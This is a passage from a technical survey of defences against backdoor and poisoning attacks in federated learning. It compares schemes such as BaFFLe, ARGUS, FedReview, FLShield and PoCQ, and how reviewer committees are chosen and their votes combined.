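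For the same reason, good results against mislabelling don't carry over to hidden triggers. Valadi and colleagues report almost full protection against what they call a backdoor, but their attackers relabelled all horses as deer, which any test set containing horses will reveal.

Wang and colleagues prove that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, so no efficient method can find every backdoor unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst case, and many actual backdoors leave traces. A defender can look for side effects on ordinary inputs or search for the trigger itself. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) instead feeds random noise into each participant's model and looks for unusual activity in its internal layers. It needs no example of the trigger, but it assumes that most participants are honest and that honest models respond more consistently than malicious ones. The second assumption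 may not hold for a hospital like H.

### BaFFLe: comparing the new model with earlier ones

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, look for side effects. They expect a new backdoor to disturb the model's ordinary errors in one or a few classes, whereas honest training changes these errors only gradually. Each round works as follows:

1. The server merges the participants' updates into a new model. It needs only the merged result, so the method works with secure aggregation.
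2. It sends the new model and the most recently accepted models, 21 of them in the standard setting, to ten randomly chosen reviewers.
3. Each reviewer runs these models on its own data and calculates two error rates for every class: how often the model puts examples of this class elsewhere, and how often it wrongly puts other examples in this class.
4. The reviewer calculates how much each rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per round.
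5. It then checks whether the newest set of changes is an outlier. The test, called the local outlier factor, compares the distance from the new set to its nearest neighbours with the distances among those neighbours. If the result is higher than the recent average, the reviewer votes to reject.
6. If at least five of the ten reviewers vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

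In BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 tests, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the reviewers had such a picture, but with the standard settings they caught every backdoored model and rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean ones. When the server ran the same test alone, it rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean models, even though it held at least as much data as the average reviewer. Each run contained only three attacks, so these results don't rule out an occasional miss. BaFFLe also caught every attack on a handwriting dataset, but there the attacker had relabelled a whole class, which is much easier to detect.

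The number of earlier models matters. When reviewers looked back over 10 rounds instead of 20, they missed every attack on the handwriting data.

Honest reviewers also make mistakes. Andreina and colleagues tested attackers who knew the method and adjusted their updates until they passed the check on the attackers' own data. In the worst case, five of the ten reviewers misjudged the resulting model. They calculate that if half of the honest reviewers can be wrong, a panel of ten can include at most three liars. The seven honest reviewers would then cast 3.5 correct votes on average, which is more than the liars' three votes but too few to reach the standard quorum of five. A quorum of four would be within reach, but three liars could then block a good model if just one honest reviewer made a mistake.

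BaFFLe has two further drawbacks over many rounds. It rejects the merged model, so the round's honest updates are lost along with the malicious one, and nobody learns who sent it. It also gives false alarms early in training, when honest updates still change the error rates a lot, so in one experiment Andreina and colleagues switched it on only after about 500 rounds. They argue that earlier backdoors do little harm because they soon fade from an immature model, and two that they planted before switching BaFFLe on did fade quickly.

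A hospital like H could trigger the same alarm. If its update makes the model mistake some common diagnoses for the rare disease, the error rates for that disease jump at all the other hospitals.

### Comparing suspected triggers with neighbours

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which searches for the trigger itself in networks without a server, where participants exchange models with a few neighbours. It rests on the observation that a real trigger is a property of the model the attacker sent. Several reviewers who examine that model should therefore find roughly the same pattern, whereas false alarms depend on each reviewer's own data and should differ between reviewers.

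When a participant receives a neighbour's model, it takes at most one of its own images per class. For each class, it searches for a small change to the images that makes the model assign them to that class. If the best of these changes works on more than half the images, the participant flags the model.

This search alone produces many false alarms. A participant whose data comes mostly from one class sends a model that leans towards that class, which looks like a backdoor. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, participants who rejected every flagged model threw out 82 per cent of all updates. The backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than if they had known who the attackers were.

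ARGUS therefore adds a second step. The participant asks the sender's other neighbours for the patterns they found, and rejects the model only if enough of them found a similar pattern. In the standard setting, one neighbour is enough. To compare two patterns, ARGUS keeps the strongest 5 per cent of pixels in each and measures how similar their arrangement is, with 1 meaning identical. Biswas and colleagues set the threshold by simulating 10,000 pairs of random patterns and taking the similarity value that only 1 per cent of the pairs exceed. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.42, and the calculation requires neither training data nor knowledge of the trigger.

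With the second step, the share of rejected updates fell from 82 to 14 per cent, close to the share sent by the two attackers among the 16 participants. The attackers in this test also lied when asked, to protect each other and to incriminate honest neighbours. The table gives the results on the same strongly non-IID data. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of choosing one.

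| Defence | Accuracy on normal images | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 78.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| Attackers known in advance | 48.4% | 0.1% |

On IID data, Multi-Krum did as well as ARGUS, so the comparison of triggers pays off mainly when honest participants differ.

A backdoor detected late can persist long after the attacker stops. In a test without a defence, one attacker stopped after 100 rounds, and 80 rounds later the backdoor's success rate had fallen by only 30 percentage points. By contrast, backdoors faded quickly in the BaFFLe experiment, where the attacker had planted each one in a single early round instead of renewing it constantly.

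ARGUS depends on honest participants to confirm each other's suspicions. Biswas and colleagues arranged 16 participants in a ring and put two attackers side by side, so that each attacker had only one honest neighbour. The backdoor worked 48.5 per cent of the time on the models of those two neighbours, who had nobody to confirm their suspicion, and 5.7 per cent of the time on the other honest models. In a group of eight with four attackers, ARGUS detected only 16 per cent of malicious updates when it required three confirmations.

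False rejections also remain common on some data. In tests with eight triggers, ARGUS rejected at most 2.4 per cent of honest updates on CIFAR-10, but between 27 and 40 per cent on handwriting data. Accuracy on the handwriting data barely fell, probably because many participants had similar examples. A network that depended on one participant for a whole class could not tolerate that many false rejections.

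### More tolerance gives backdoors more room

The more a scheme tolerates unusual updates, the more room it gives an attacker. Biswas and colleagues measured this by varying the similarity threshold on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data. A higher threshold is more tolerant because reviewers must agree more closely before they reject a model.

| Similarity threshold | Updates rejected | Accuracy on normal images | Success rate of the backdoor |
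|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reject everything flagged) | 75.7% | 45.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.27 | 37.7% | 44.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.42 (calculated in advance) | 13.3% | 54.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.57 | 11.4% | 55.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.72 | 8.4% | 50.9% | 47.7% |
| 1 (reject nothing) | 0% | 45.0% | 79.0% |

Moving from 0.42 to 0.57 gains one point of accuracy but doubles the backdoor's success rate, and at 0.72 the defence has largely failed. Compared with rejecting everything flagged, confirmation at 0.42 adds nine points of accuracy and lets the backdoor through only slightly more often. Evidence from other reviewers improves the trade-off between rejecting honest data and admitting backdoors, which changing a single reviewer's threshold cannot do.

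This evidence is available only for some backdoors. ARGUS searches for a small pattern added to an image, such as a square in the corner. Biswas and colleagues say that it doesn't cover semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature of the scene, like the striped background in the BaFFLe experiment. Semantic backdoors most resemble honest rare data. The attacker teaches the model that certain unfamiliar cars are birds, much as H teaches it that certain unfamiliar scans show a rare disease. H's labels are correct, unlike the attacker's, but a reviewer without such scans cannot check that.

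Someone who can judge the labels has to look at examples. For H, an outside doctor could examine a few scans at the hospital, so the scans never leave the building. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes having a participant's machine prove that it carried out the training properly. This would help to rule out tampering with the training, but correct training on wrong labels still produces a harmful update.

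Investigators can also wait until the finished model makes a suspicious mistake and then work out who caused it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) does this using stored information from training, and its method flagged no honest participants in its CIFAR-10 tests. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged at least eight honest participants in every test. Until a participant's case is clear, suspension is safer than permanent removal. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that permanent removal could shut out honest participants.

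## Choosing reviewers and combining their reports

A single reviewer may lack the data needed to judge an update, or may lie about it, so schemes collect several reports on each update and combine them. The designer has to decide who reviews, how many reviewers to use and what to do when they disagree.

### Complaints that lower an update's weight

In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the participants who train in a round also review it. The server shuffles the round's updates, averages them in small groups and sends each group's average to a few participants whose own updates are not in it. In one setup, 50 participants trained per round, and each of the ten groups had three reviewers. Grouping saves bandwidth and can also expose an attacker, because an update scaled up to dominate an average of 50 is far too large for a group of five and lowers that group's accuracy.

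Complaints from reviewers lower a group's weight in the merge. For e reviewers and r complaints, where r is at least 1, the formula is

weight = v × [1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²], or zero if this is negative

Here v is the weight after one complaint, normally 0.5. A group without complaints keeps its full weight. With ten reviewers, one to five complaints reduce the weight to 0.50, 0.47, 0.38, 0.22 and 0, respectively. With three reviewers, two complaints remove a group.

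Zhao and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 after testing a merge of ten groups, one of which carried an attack. The attack still worked at 0.75, but its success rate fell to about 15 per cent at 0.5.

The rule makes it hard for malicious reviewers to protect a harmful update, because one honest complaint halves its weight. With ten malicious participants among 100, Zhao and colleagues give a probability of 0.0003 that all three reviewers of a poisoned group are malicious. But malicious reviewers can easily use the rule to harm honest participants. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.2 probability of being malicious, and malicious reviewers complain about every honest group. Then 49 per cent of honest groups get at least one false complaint and lose at least half their weight, and 10 per cent get at least two and drop out.

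### FedReview step by step

FedReview, by Zheng and colleagues, has reviewers rank individual updates. In the standard experiment with 100 participants, a round works as follows:

1. The server picks ten participants at random, who train and send in their updates.
2. It picks ten reviewers at random from the other 90 and sends each of them all ten updates.
3. Each reviewer measures the loss after each update on its own data, ranks the updates and counts how many of the losses are unusually high.
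4. The server takes the median of the ten counts. Call it n.
5. Each reviewer's n worst-ranked updates get one vote each.
6. The server discards the n updates with the most votes and averages the rest.

A reviewer cannot gain extra votes by reporting a high count, because n is the same for everyone. Zheng and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the server always discards n updates, even if some of them have no majority against them. A good estimate of n is therefore important.

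### Counting the outliers

Reviewers count the losses above the cut-off m + k × s introduced earlier, where m is the median loss and s is the square root of the median squared distance from m. Suppose the round has six updates with these losses:

0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.85, 1.60

The median is 0.815 and s is about 0.021. With the default k = 1, the cut-off is 0.836, so the reviewer counts both the harmful update at 1.60 and the honest one at 0.85. With k = 3, the cut-off is 0.877, and only 1.60 lies above it.

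At its default setting, FedReview counts about a quarter of the updates as malicious when all of them are honest. If two of ten updates are malicious and have very high losses, the count is typically about three. FedReview therefore discards two or three of every ten updates whether or not anyone is attacking.

Zheng and colleagues found that k made little difference when 20 per cent of participants were malicious. This is plausible, since the harmful updates in their tests were far above any of these cut-offs and losing one more honest update does little harm. But the surplus gives liars some influence even when they are a minority. If n is 3 and only two updates are harmful, honest reviewers will agree on those two and scatter their third votes. Two liars who vote for the same honest update may then decide which honest update the server discards.

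*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* uses a similar rule but multiplies the median distance by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. In the example, this would raise the cut-off at k = 1 to about 0.845, so the honest score of 0.85 would still count as an outlier. The scheme also adds a more useful fallback for rounds in which most scores are nearly identical. The median distance is then close to zero and tiny differences look like outliers, so the scheme replaces it with the standard deviation or 0.001, whichever is larger.

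### How well FedReview worked

Zheng and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, Purchase-100 (shopping records), and EMNIST and FEMNIST (both handwriting). In each round, 30 of the 3,597 participants trained on FEMNIST, and ten of 100 trained on each of the other datasets. The 20 per cent of participants who were malicious sent updates that were reversed and multiplied by five, as described earlier, and ranked malicious updates above honest ones when they reviewed.

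Each cell gives the final accuracy in per cent, first under attack and then without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues tested ARFED, a defence that removes outlying updates, only under attack.

| Method | Purchase-100 | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging (FedAvg) | 0.4 / 85.5 | 2.1 / 81.1 | 10.0 / 87.8 | 3.4 / 62.5 |
| Median | 37.6 / 85.3 | 30.2 / 78.3 | 10.1 / 85.6 | 49.1 / 62.3 |
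| Trimmed mean | 52.1 / 84.7 | 48.3 / 79.4 | 11.3 / 87.7 | 23.2 / 61.2 |
| ARFED | 50.0 / – | 62.8 / – | 66.2 / – | 51.4 / – |
| FedReview | 83.0 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 80.5 | 84.6 / 87.8 | 56.5 / 62.6 |

Under attack, FedReview ended two to six percentage points below where plain averaging ended without an attacker. It beat the best alternative by margins ranging from five points on FEMNIST to 31 on Purchase-100.

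The attack in the table is easy for FedReview to detect, because reversed and enlarged updates raise the loss on almost anyone's data. Zheng and colleagues say that FedReview also substantially limits the damage from attackers who know the method, but they give no accuracies for this case. They report that a version for non-IID data loses two to four percentage points in most settings.

### How many reviewers are enough

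FedReview depends on honest reviewers outnumbering malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that if 20 per cent of participants are malicious and the server draws at least ten reviewers, malicious reviewers outnumber honest ones in less than 1 per cent of draws. But the server draws again in every round, so the chance of at least one malicious majority grows with the number of rounds.

Suppose that each of N reviewers is malicious with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a malicious majority in one round is

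P = Σ C(N, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(N − j), summed over every j greater than N/2

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from N. For N = 10 and q = 0.2, P is 0.64 per cent. The chance that this happens at least once in T rounds is

1 − (1 − P)^T

which is 47 per cent for 100 rounds. With 20 reviewers, P falls to 0.056 per cent, and the chance over 100 rounds falls to 5.5 per cent. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the malicious share.

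| Reviewers per round | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 47% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.007% | 5.5% | 82% |
| 40 | below 0.001% | 0.05% | 22% |

*Chance of at least one malicious majority in 100 rounds.*

The rule for handling ties also matters. If 20 per cent of contributors are malicious and ten are chosen at random as reviewers, exactly five of the ten will be malicious in 2.6 per cent of rounds. If a tie lets a harmful update through, the risk of accepting one rises from 0.64 to 3.3 per cent per round, and from 47 to 96 per cent over 100 rounds.

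The risk is somewhat lower when the server picks reviewers from a small pool and picks nobody twice in a round, because each malicious reviewer it picks leaves fewer to pick. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious, a group of ten reviewers has a malicious majority in 0.39 per cent of rounds, which gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one such round in 100. Some of the training runs by Zheng and colleagues may well have included such a round, yet final accuracy was high. One bad round doesn't necessarily ruin a model, since the next round has new reviewers and honest updates can repair the damage, though a backdoor that enters in that round may last longer.

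Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied the same problem for participants who send updates, because robust aggregation also fails when most of the updates in a round are malicious. Their formula gives a sample size that avoids a malicious majority in all T rounds with probability at least p:

N = ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D + 2, with the fraction rounded up

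D = ½ × ln(0.5 / q) + ½ × ln(0.5 / (1 − q))

For q = 0.2, T = 100 and p = 0.99, D is 0.223 and N is 50. This estimate is cautious, since the binomial formula shows that N = 30 is enough. It is more useful for showing how N grows. Training for 10,000 rounds instead of 100 raises N only from 50 to 71, because N depends on the logarithm of T. As q approaches one half, however, D approaches zero and N grows without limit.

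Allouah and colleagues also tested this with 150 participants, 30 of them malicious, over 500 rounds. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 participants per round.

A designer can also start from an acceptable total risk and divide it among the votes. *DICE* (2026), a blockchain-based scheme for adapting pretrained models, sets its committee parameters this way. To keep the total risk over 100 votes to 1 per cent, each vote must have a failure probability of at most 0.01 per cent. If 20 per cent of participants are malicious, a committee of 30 has a failure probability of 0.005 per cent, which is within that limit.

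If every participant reviews every update, a malicious minority cannot become a majority through random selection of reviewers. *FIDELIS* (2025) uses this approach and requires an update to receive more than half of the votes. With 100 participants and 100 updates, this takes 10,000 tests per round, compared with 100 in FedReview.

### Drawing or electing the committee

The calculations above assume a fair random draw, which in FedReview depends on an honest server. BRAIN, the scheme in *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023), selects committees with a verifiable random function, a cryptographic method of generating random values that anyone can check. It also bars participants from any committee that scores their own update.

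Other schemes choose reviewers by their past scores. *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* describes BFLC, which can fill the next committee with the participants whose updates scored best. The paper argues that this makes an attack harder than random selection does, because an attacker has to send good updates to join the committee. It also argues that if most members of the first committee are honest, no malicious participant can ever join.

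That last argument assumes that malicious participants send bad updates from the start. The designers also consider attackers who behave well until they hold half the seats, and conclude that attackers are likely to reach half only if more than half of all participants are malicious. But this calculation covers only a single draw from 1,000 participants. The conclusion holds for committees with hundreds of members, but a committee of ten drawn every round is much less safe, as the table above shows.

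Elections also make a takeover last longer. A malicious majority can elect its accomplices as successors by giving them high scores, whereas a random draw would probably replace that majority in the next round. BFLC and *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) bar members from serving twice in a row, but this does not keep out their accomplices.

Election by score can also exclude unusual data. Hospital H, which came last in all nine reviews, would never win a seat, so the committee would still lack examples of H's rare disease and keep rejecting H's updates. BFLC's designers acknowledge that election by score may make the representation of data more uneven. A random draw would occasionally include H.

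### Mean, median or vote

Suppose five reviewers test a good update and a harmful one. Four report accuracies of 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 for the good update, and 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12 for the harmful one. The fifth lies and reports 0 for the good update and 1 for the harmful one.

| Way of combining the reports | Good update | Harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Weighted mean, with half the weight on the liar | 0.30 | 0.56 |
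| Median | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Votes to accept (accuracy above 0.5) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The mean still puts the updates in the right order, but the gap is much smaller, which matters when the server turns scores into weights. In *Federated Testing (FedTest)* (Ghaleb, Obeed and colleagues, 2025), a changing group of participants reports accuracies, and the server uses a moving average that gives recent rounds more weight. It then raises the scores to the fourth power to favour good updates. If the server averaged the reports in the example before this step, four honest reviewers would give the good update 885 times the weight of the harmful one. Adding the liar would reduce that to about eight times. The malicious participants in the FedTest experiments sent random parameters, so the experiments did not test the effect of false reports.

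A weighted mean can do better than a plain one if the most reliable reviewers have the most weight. But if the weights depend on unverified claims, such as how much data a participant says it has, a liar can get more weight than the reliable reviewers, as in the table.

The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as most reports are honest. BFLC and BRAIN both use it. In BFLC's experiments, malicious committee members gave malicious updates scores of 90 to 100 per cent. BFLC still withstood a larger share of malicious participants than plain averaging or a coordinate-wise median of the updates. The median works best when the same reviewers test all the updates. If different reviewers test different updates, an update sent to reviewers with difficult data will look worse than it is. Using ranks instead of scores doesn't solve this unless each reviewer tests enough updates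 to compare.

Reviewers can also give grades, such as "poor" or "good", instead of numbers. *FedMaJ* (Choukri, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) uses grades to choose between aggregation rules instead of between updates. Participants grade the model that each rule would produce, and the rule with the highest median grade wins. If two rules tie, the server removes one median grade from each and compares the new medians. For example, the grades 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 both have a median of 3, but removing one 3 from each leaves the first set with the higher median. In tests with extreme evaluations, the choice of rule was more stable with median grades than with average scores. *FedMaJ* assumes that participants grade as instructed and leaves strategic grading to future work.

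Both the median and a majority vote ignore a minority that is right. If only four of ten reviewers have data on which a backdoor causes unusual errors, a majority vote accepts the model. Andreina and colleagues therefore argue against relying on a simple majority when data is non-IID, and instead set a quorum, the number of negative votes needed to reject a model. With n reviewers, of whom f lie, and honest reviewers who are always right, the quorum must satisfy

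f < quorum ≤ n − f

so that liars can neither reject a good model alone nor save a harmful one. For ten reviewers and three liars, any quorum from four to seven works. In the CIFAR-10 tests, where honest reviewers sometimes erred, quorums of five to seven worked best. Lower ones caused slightly more false alarms, and higher ones missed more backdoors.

The number of liars also varies from round to round. At 20 per cent malicious and a quorum of five, liars can block a good model in 3.3 per cent of rounds and prevent the rejection of a harmful one in 0.64 per cent. With a quorum of four, the figures are 12 per cent and 0.09 per cent. A lower quorum therefore makes sense if a backdoor would do much more harm than a lost round.

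### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Adding reviewers helps less if they tend to be wrong about the same updates. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has at least three reviewers vote on each update and considers the case in which each is wrong 15 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong only 6 per cent of the time. But the paper estimates a correlation of about 0.22 between their errors, based on how often its reviewers agreed. In a simple model with that correlation, all three share a single verdict in 22 per cent of cases and judge independently in the rest, and the majority is wrong 8 per cent of the time. The paper's formula gives only an upper limit of 16.9 per cent, which is worse than a single reviewer, so it does not establish that voting helps.

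Jia and colleagues choose reviewers from different regions and give each one a different part of a public test set to make shared errors less likely. In a federation without a public test set, the variety has to come from the reviewers' own data. The nine hospitals that have never seen H's rare disease all make the same mistake about its update, so their nine votes provide no more information than one.

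## Detecting dishonest reviewers

Medians and quorums limit how far a minority of dishonest reviewers can change a verdict, but they don't identify those reviewers, who can lie again in the next round.

Reviewers lie for different reasons. Some bad-mouth honest participants by giving them falsely negative reviews, for example to push a rival hospital out of the federation. Colluding reviewers praise each other's updates to get harmful ones accepted or to collect larger rewards. Lazy reviewers want the reward without doing the tests, so they copy another reviewer's report or guess the expected verdict. Guessing works well when most updates are good. If 80 per cent of updates deserve acceptance, a reviewer who always votes to accept is right 80 per cent of the time.

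### Why disagreement is not proof

Take hospital H again, the only one with scans of a rare disease. Suppose another hospital's update lowers the loss on the common diagnoses by 0.01 but raises it on the rare disease by 0.10, because the model has started to forget that disease. The other reviewers measure +0.01 and vote to accept. The rare disease accounts for 30 per cent of H's scans, so H measures

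0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.10 = −0.023

and votes to reject. A bad-mouthing reviewer would also cast a lone negative vote. A scheme that penalised lone dissenters would punish H for the only review that noticed the harm, while the lazy reviewer who always accepts would keep a perfect record.

FLShield changes what reviewers measure so that honest reports resemble each other and false ones stand out. PoCQ has reviewers publish numbers that other participants can recompute.

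### FLShield: making honest reports agree

FLShield's reviewers report the change in loss separately for each class. In the example, H reports +0.01 for each common diagnosis and −0.10 for the rare disease. The others also report +0.01 for each common diagnosis but leave the rare disease blank, so their reports now agree with H's on every class that both cover.

Kabir and colleagues checked this on pictures of clothing, with reviewers who each had half their data from one main class. The average distance between two reviewers' reports was 0.0126 if the reviewers shared a main class and 0.0128 if they didn't. When reviewers reported only one overall change in loss per model, their reports split into groups by main class.

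As mentioned earlier, FLShield's reviewers test blends of several updates. The server can build these in two ways. The one-to-one method makes a blend for each update Δ:

blend = θ + (1 − τ) × Δ + τ × (weighted average of the other updates)

weight of another update u = max(0, cosine of Δ and u) / ‖u‖

The default τ is 0.75, so a contributor's own update makes up only a quarter of its blend. Suppose that A and C honestly send (3, 4) and (4, 3), and B maliciously sends (4, −3). The cosine is 0.96 between A and C, 0.28 between B and C, and 0 between A and B. B's update then makes up none of A's blend, 17 per cent of C's and 25 per cent of its own, so B's blend should score worst. Attackers who send similar updates are easier to detect, because each one's blend includes more of the others' updates.

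The clustering method groups similar updates and averages each group. The server tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the updates best. This leaves fewer models to test, which suits large federations. With few participants, a group may mix honest and malicious updates, so Kabir and colleagues recommend one-to-one blends in that case.

A round then continues as follows:

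1. The server sends each blend to randomly chosen reviewers, who report the change in loss for every class they have enough examples of.
2. The server fills the blanks with estimates based on the other reports.
3. It fits a boundary around the bulk of the reports and discards those outside it.
4. It averages the remaining reports on each blend, takes the result for the worst class and keeps the better half of the blends.
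5. It shortens any very long updates among those behind the chosen blends, and averages them into the new model.

In the last step, the server merges the original updates instead of the blends, because even good blends contain some malicious material. When the server merged the blends, 8.6 per cent of their content was malicious, and a backdoor worked 51 per cent of the time. Merging the original updates reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.4 per cent.

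### How well the filter works

Kabir and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of participants malicious. The dishonest reviewers knew the method and adjusted their reports to look honest while moving malicious blends into the better half. In a test with mislabelled data, FLShield caught 10 per cent of the malicious updates without the filter and all of them with it. The final model recognised 15.7 per cent of the attacked class without the filter and 83.4 per cent with it. The weakest result came from the clustering version against a backdoor, when the reviewers changed their true reports as little as possible. In that test, the clustering version caught 90 per cent of the malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 2.5 per cent of the time.

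Blending turned out to be essential. When reviewers tested the updates unblended, the defence failed.

In another test, on the clothing pictures, Kabir and colleagues raised the share of participants who mislabelled one class from 10 to 45 per cent, in five-point steps. They report no noticeable drop in performance for either version of FLShield, while plain averaging got worse.

The experiments tested dishonest reviewers who tried to pass as honest, but not ones who tried to outnumber the honest reviewers. If 45 per cent of participants are malicious and the server draws ten reviewers at random, the malicious ones have a majority in 26 per cent of draws. If they then all send the same false report, most reports will be false and the filter may discard the honest ones.

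Rare classes are another weak point, because if only one reviewer reports on a class, the server's estimates for that class depend entirely on that report. FLShield ranks blends by their worst class, so a dishonest reviewer who claimed to have examples of a rare disease might be able to get any update it reviewed rejected. FLShield also keeps only half of the blends even when nobody is attacking, so the one-to-one version discards half of the honest updates. Kabir and colleagues consider this useful because it removes updates that generalise poorly, but H's update might well be one of them.

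### PoCQ: publishing the evidence behind a vote

*Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021) introduced VBFL, in which the blockchain records each validator's vote. Nobody else can check the accuracy on which a validator based its vote, because the test data is private. PoCQ avoids this problem because its length and direction tests need no test data.

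It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. Publishing the hash of an update therefore commits a participant to that update without revealing it. A round works as follows:

1. Each participant trains, then publishes a signed hash of its update and four lengths, one for each of the model's weight matrices.
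2. Once all the commitments are in, each participant sends its update to four to six reviewers. A public calculation based on the previous block of the blockchain determines who they are, so nobody can choose their own reviewers and everyone knows who reviewed whom.
3. Each reviewer checks the update against the hash and the lengths. It then compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds, which are its own and those of the other participants it is reviewing.
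4. The reviewer publishes its vote together with the four length ratios and the cosine.
5. The participants recompute what they can, permanently remove anyone whose records contradict each other, and discard that participant's votes. The remaining votes count in proportion to the reviewers' reputations.

Everyone commits to an update before anyone reveals one, so an attacker cannot fit its update to the honest updates of the same round. An exact copy of someone else's update has the same hash as the original, which exposes the free rider without testing the update.

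### Which votes others can check

Suppose a reviewer votes to reject an update and publishes length ratios of 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0 and a cosine of 0.4. All of these are within PoCQ's limits, so the reviewer was required to vote to accept, and the contradiction is enough to remove the reviewer. The reviewer could instead claim that two of the ratios were 3.0, above the limit of 2.5. But everyone can see the lengths and knows which updates the reviewer held, so anyone can recalculate the ratios and expose the lie.

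A false cosine is harder to detect, because only the assigned reviewers receive the updates needed to calculate it. If a reviewer claims a cosine of −0.5, the rejected participant can challenge the vote. The reviewer must then disclose the updates it used, and the hashes prevent it from substituting others. A reviewer that lied or refuses to answer is permanently removed. If the reviewer was right, the challenger loses reputation.

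Only a participant whose update was rejected can make a challenge. If a reviewer invents a favourable cosine similarity for an accomplice's harmful update, the accomplice has no reason to complain. Honest reviewers of the same update may outvote the dishonest reviewer, but they cannot prove under the rules that the score was invented.

| What the reviewer reports | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Length ratios | Anyone, from the published lengths |
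| A vote that should follow from the published numbers | Anyone |
| Cosine behind a rejection | Anyone, once the rejected participant has challenged it |
| Cosine behind an approval | Nobody, because no one can demand the updates |
| Loss or accuracy on private data, as in VBFL | Nobody |

Recomputation shows that a reviewer applied the rule correctly. It doesn't show that the rule gave the right verdict.

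### How PoCQ performed

Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ with VBFL and LBFL, a blockchain scheme whose scores depend partly on how much data participants report having. Four of the 20 participants were malicious. The table shows averages over five attacks. Precision is the share of rejected updates that were malicious, so rejecting updates at random would give a precision of about 0.20.

| | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
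|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, non-IID data | 0.581 | 0.391 | 0.181 |
| Precision, IID data | 0.878 | 0.171 | 0.287 |
| Malicious updates rejected, non-IID | 39% | 29% | 58% |
| Malicious updates rejected, IID | 41% | 34% | 62% |
| Honest updates rejected, non-IID | 1.1% | 7.7% | 76.5% |
| Honest updates rejected, IID | 0.2% | 35.7% | 45.6% |

PoCQ's average precision is 49 per cent higher than that of the better of the other two schemes on non-IID data and 206 per cent higher on IID data. These relative gains overstate the improvement because the other schemes did little better than chance, or worse. PoCQ also let through about 60 per cent of malicious updates, though it has the advantage of rarely rejecting honest ones. Its precision varied widely between attacks. On non-IID data, it was 1.0 against reversed updates and 0 against the crafted attack described earlier.

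The tests are quick because reviewers don't retrain anything. Validation in PoCQ took each reviewer 125 milliseconds per round, compared with 253 in LBFL and 1,530 in VBFL. But PoCQ has more signatures to verify, and verifying them brought the total to 296 milliseconds, only slightly less than LBFL's 308.

Abed and colleagues also tested PoCQ against bad-mouthing reviewers, who rejected every update they received, and against free riders. All these tests used non-IID data, on which the model reached 77.59 per cent accuracy without an attack.

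| Dishonest participants, out of 20 | Caught | Honest participants lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bad-mouthing | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 bad-mouthing | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
| 9 bad-mouthing | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |
| 6 bad-mouthing and 4 sending crafted updates | The 6 bad-mouthing | 4 | 67.72% |
| 4 replaying their own old updates | 4 | 0 | 77.15% |
| 4 copying others' updates | 4 | 0 | 77.65% |
| 4 replaying with small changes | 2 | 0 | 74.93% |
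| 4 copying with small changes | 0 | 0 | 77.20% |

PoCQ caught all the bad-mouthing reviewers because their votes contradicted the evidence. The tests therefore don't show how well challenges work against reviewers who invent a cosine similarity to match their votes. They also don't include reviewers who praise each other.

In the mixed attack, removing the six bad-mouthing reviewers and suspending four honest participants left ten active, including all four who were sending crafted updates. As a side effect, those four went from 20 to 40 per cent of active participants.

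### Committing to a report before seeing the others

In PoCQ, a lazy reviewer gains little by copying another reviewer's results, because each reviewer compares updates with a different set. Copying is a bigger problem when everyone uses the same test data, as in *DICE*. *DICE* also requires reviewers to follow the same calculation rules, so honest results are identical. If two reviewers disagree about the same input, at least one is wrong, but a lazy reviewer can still copy the right answer.

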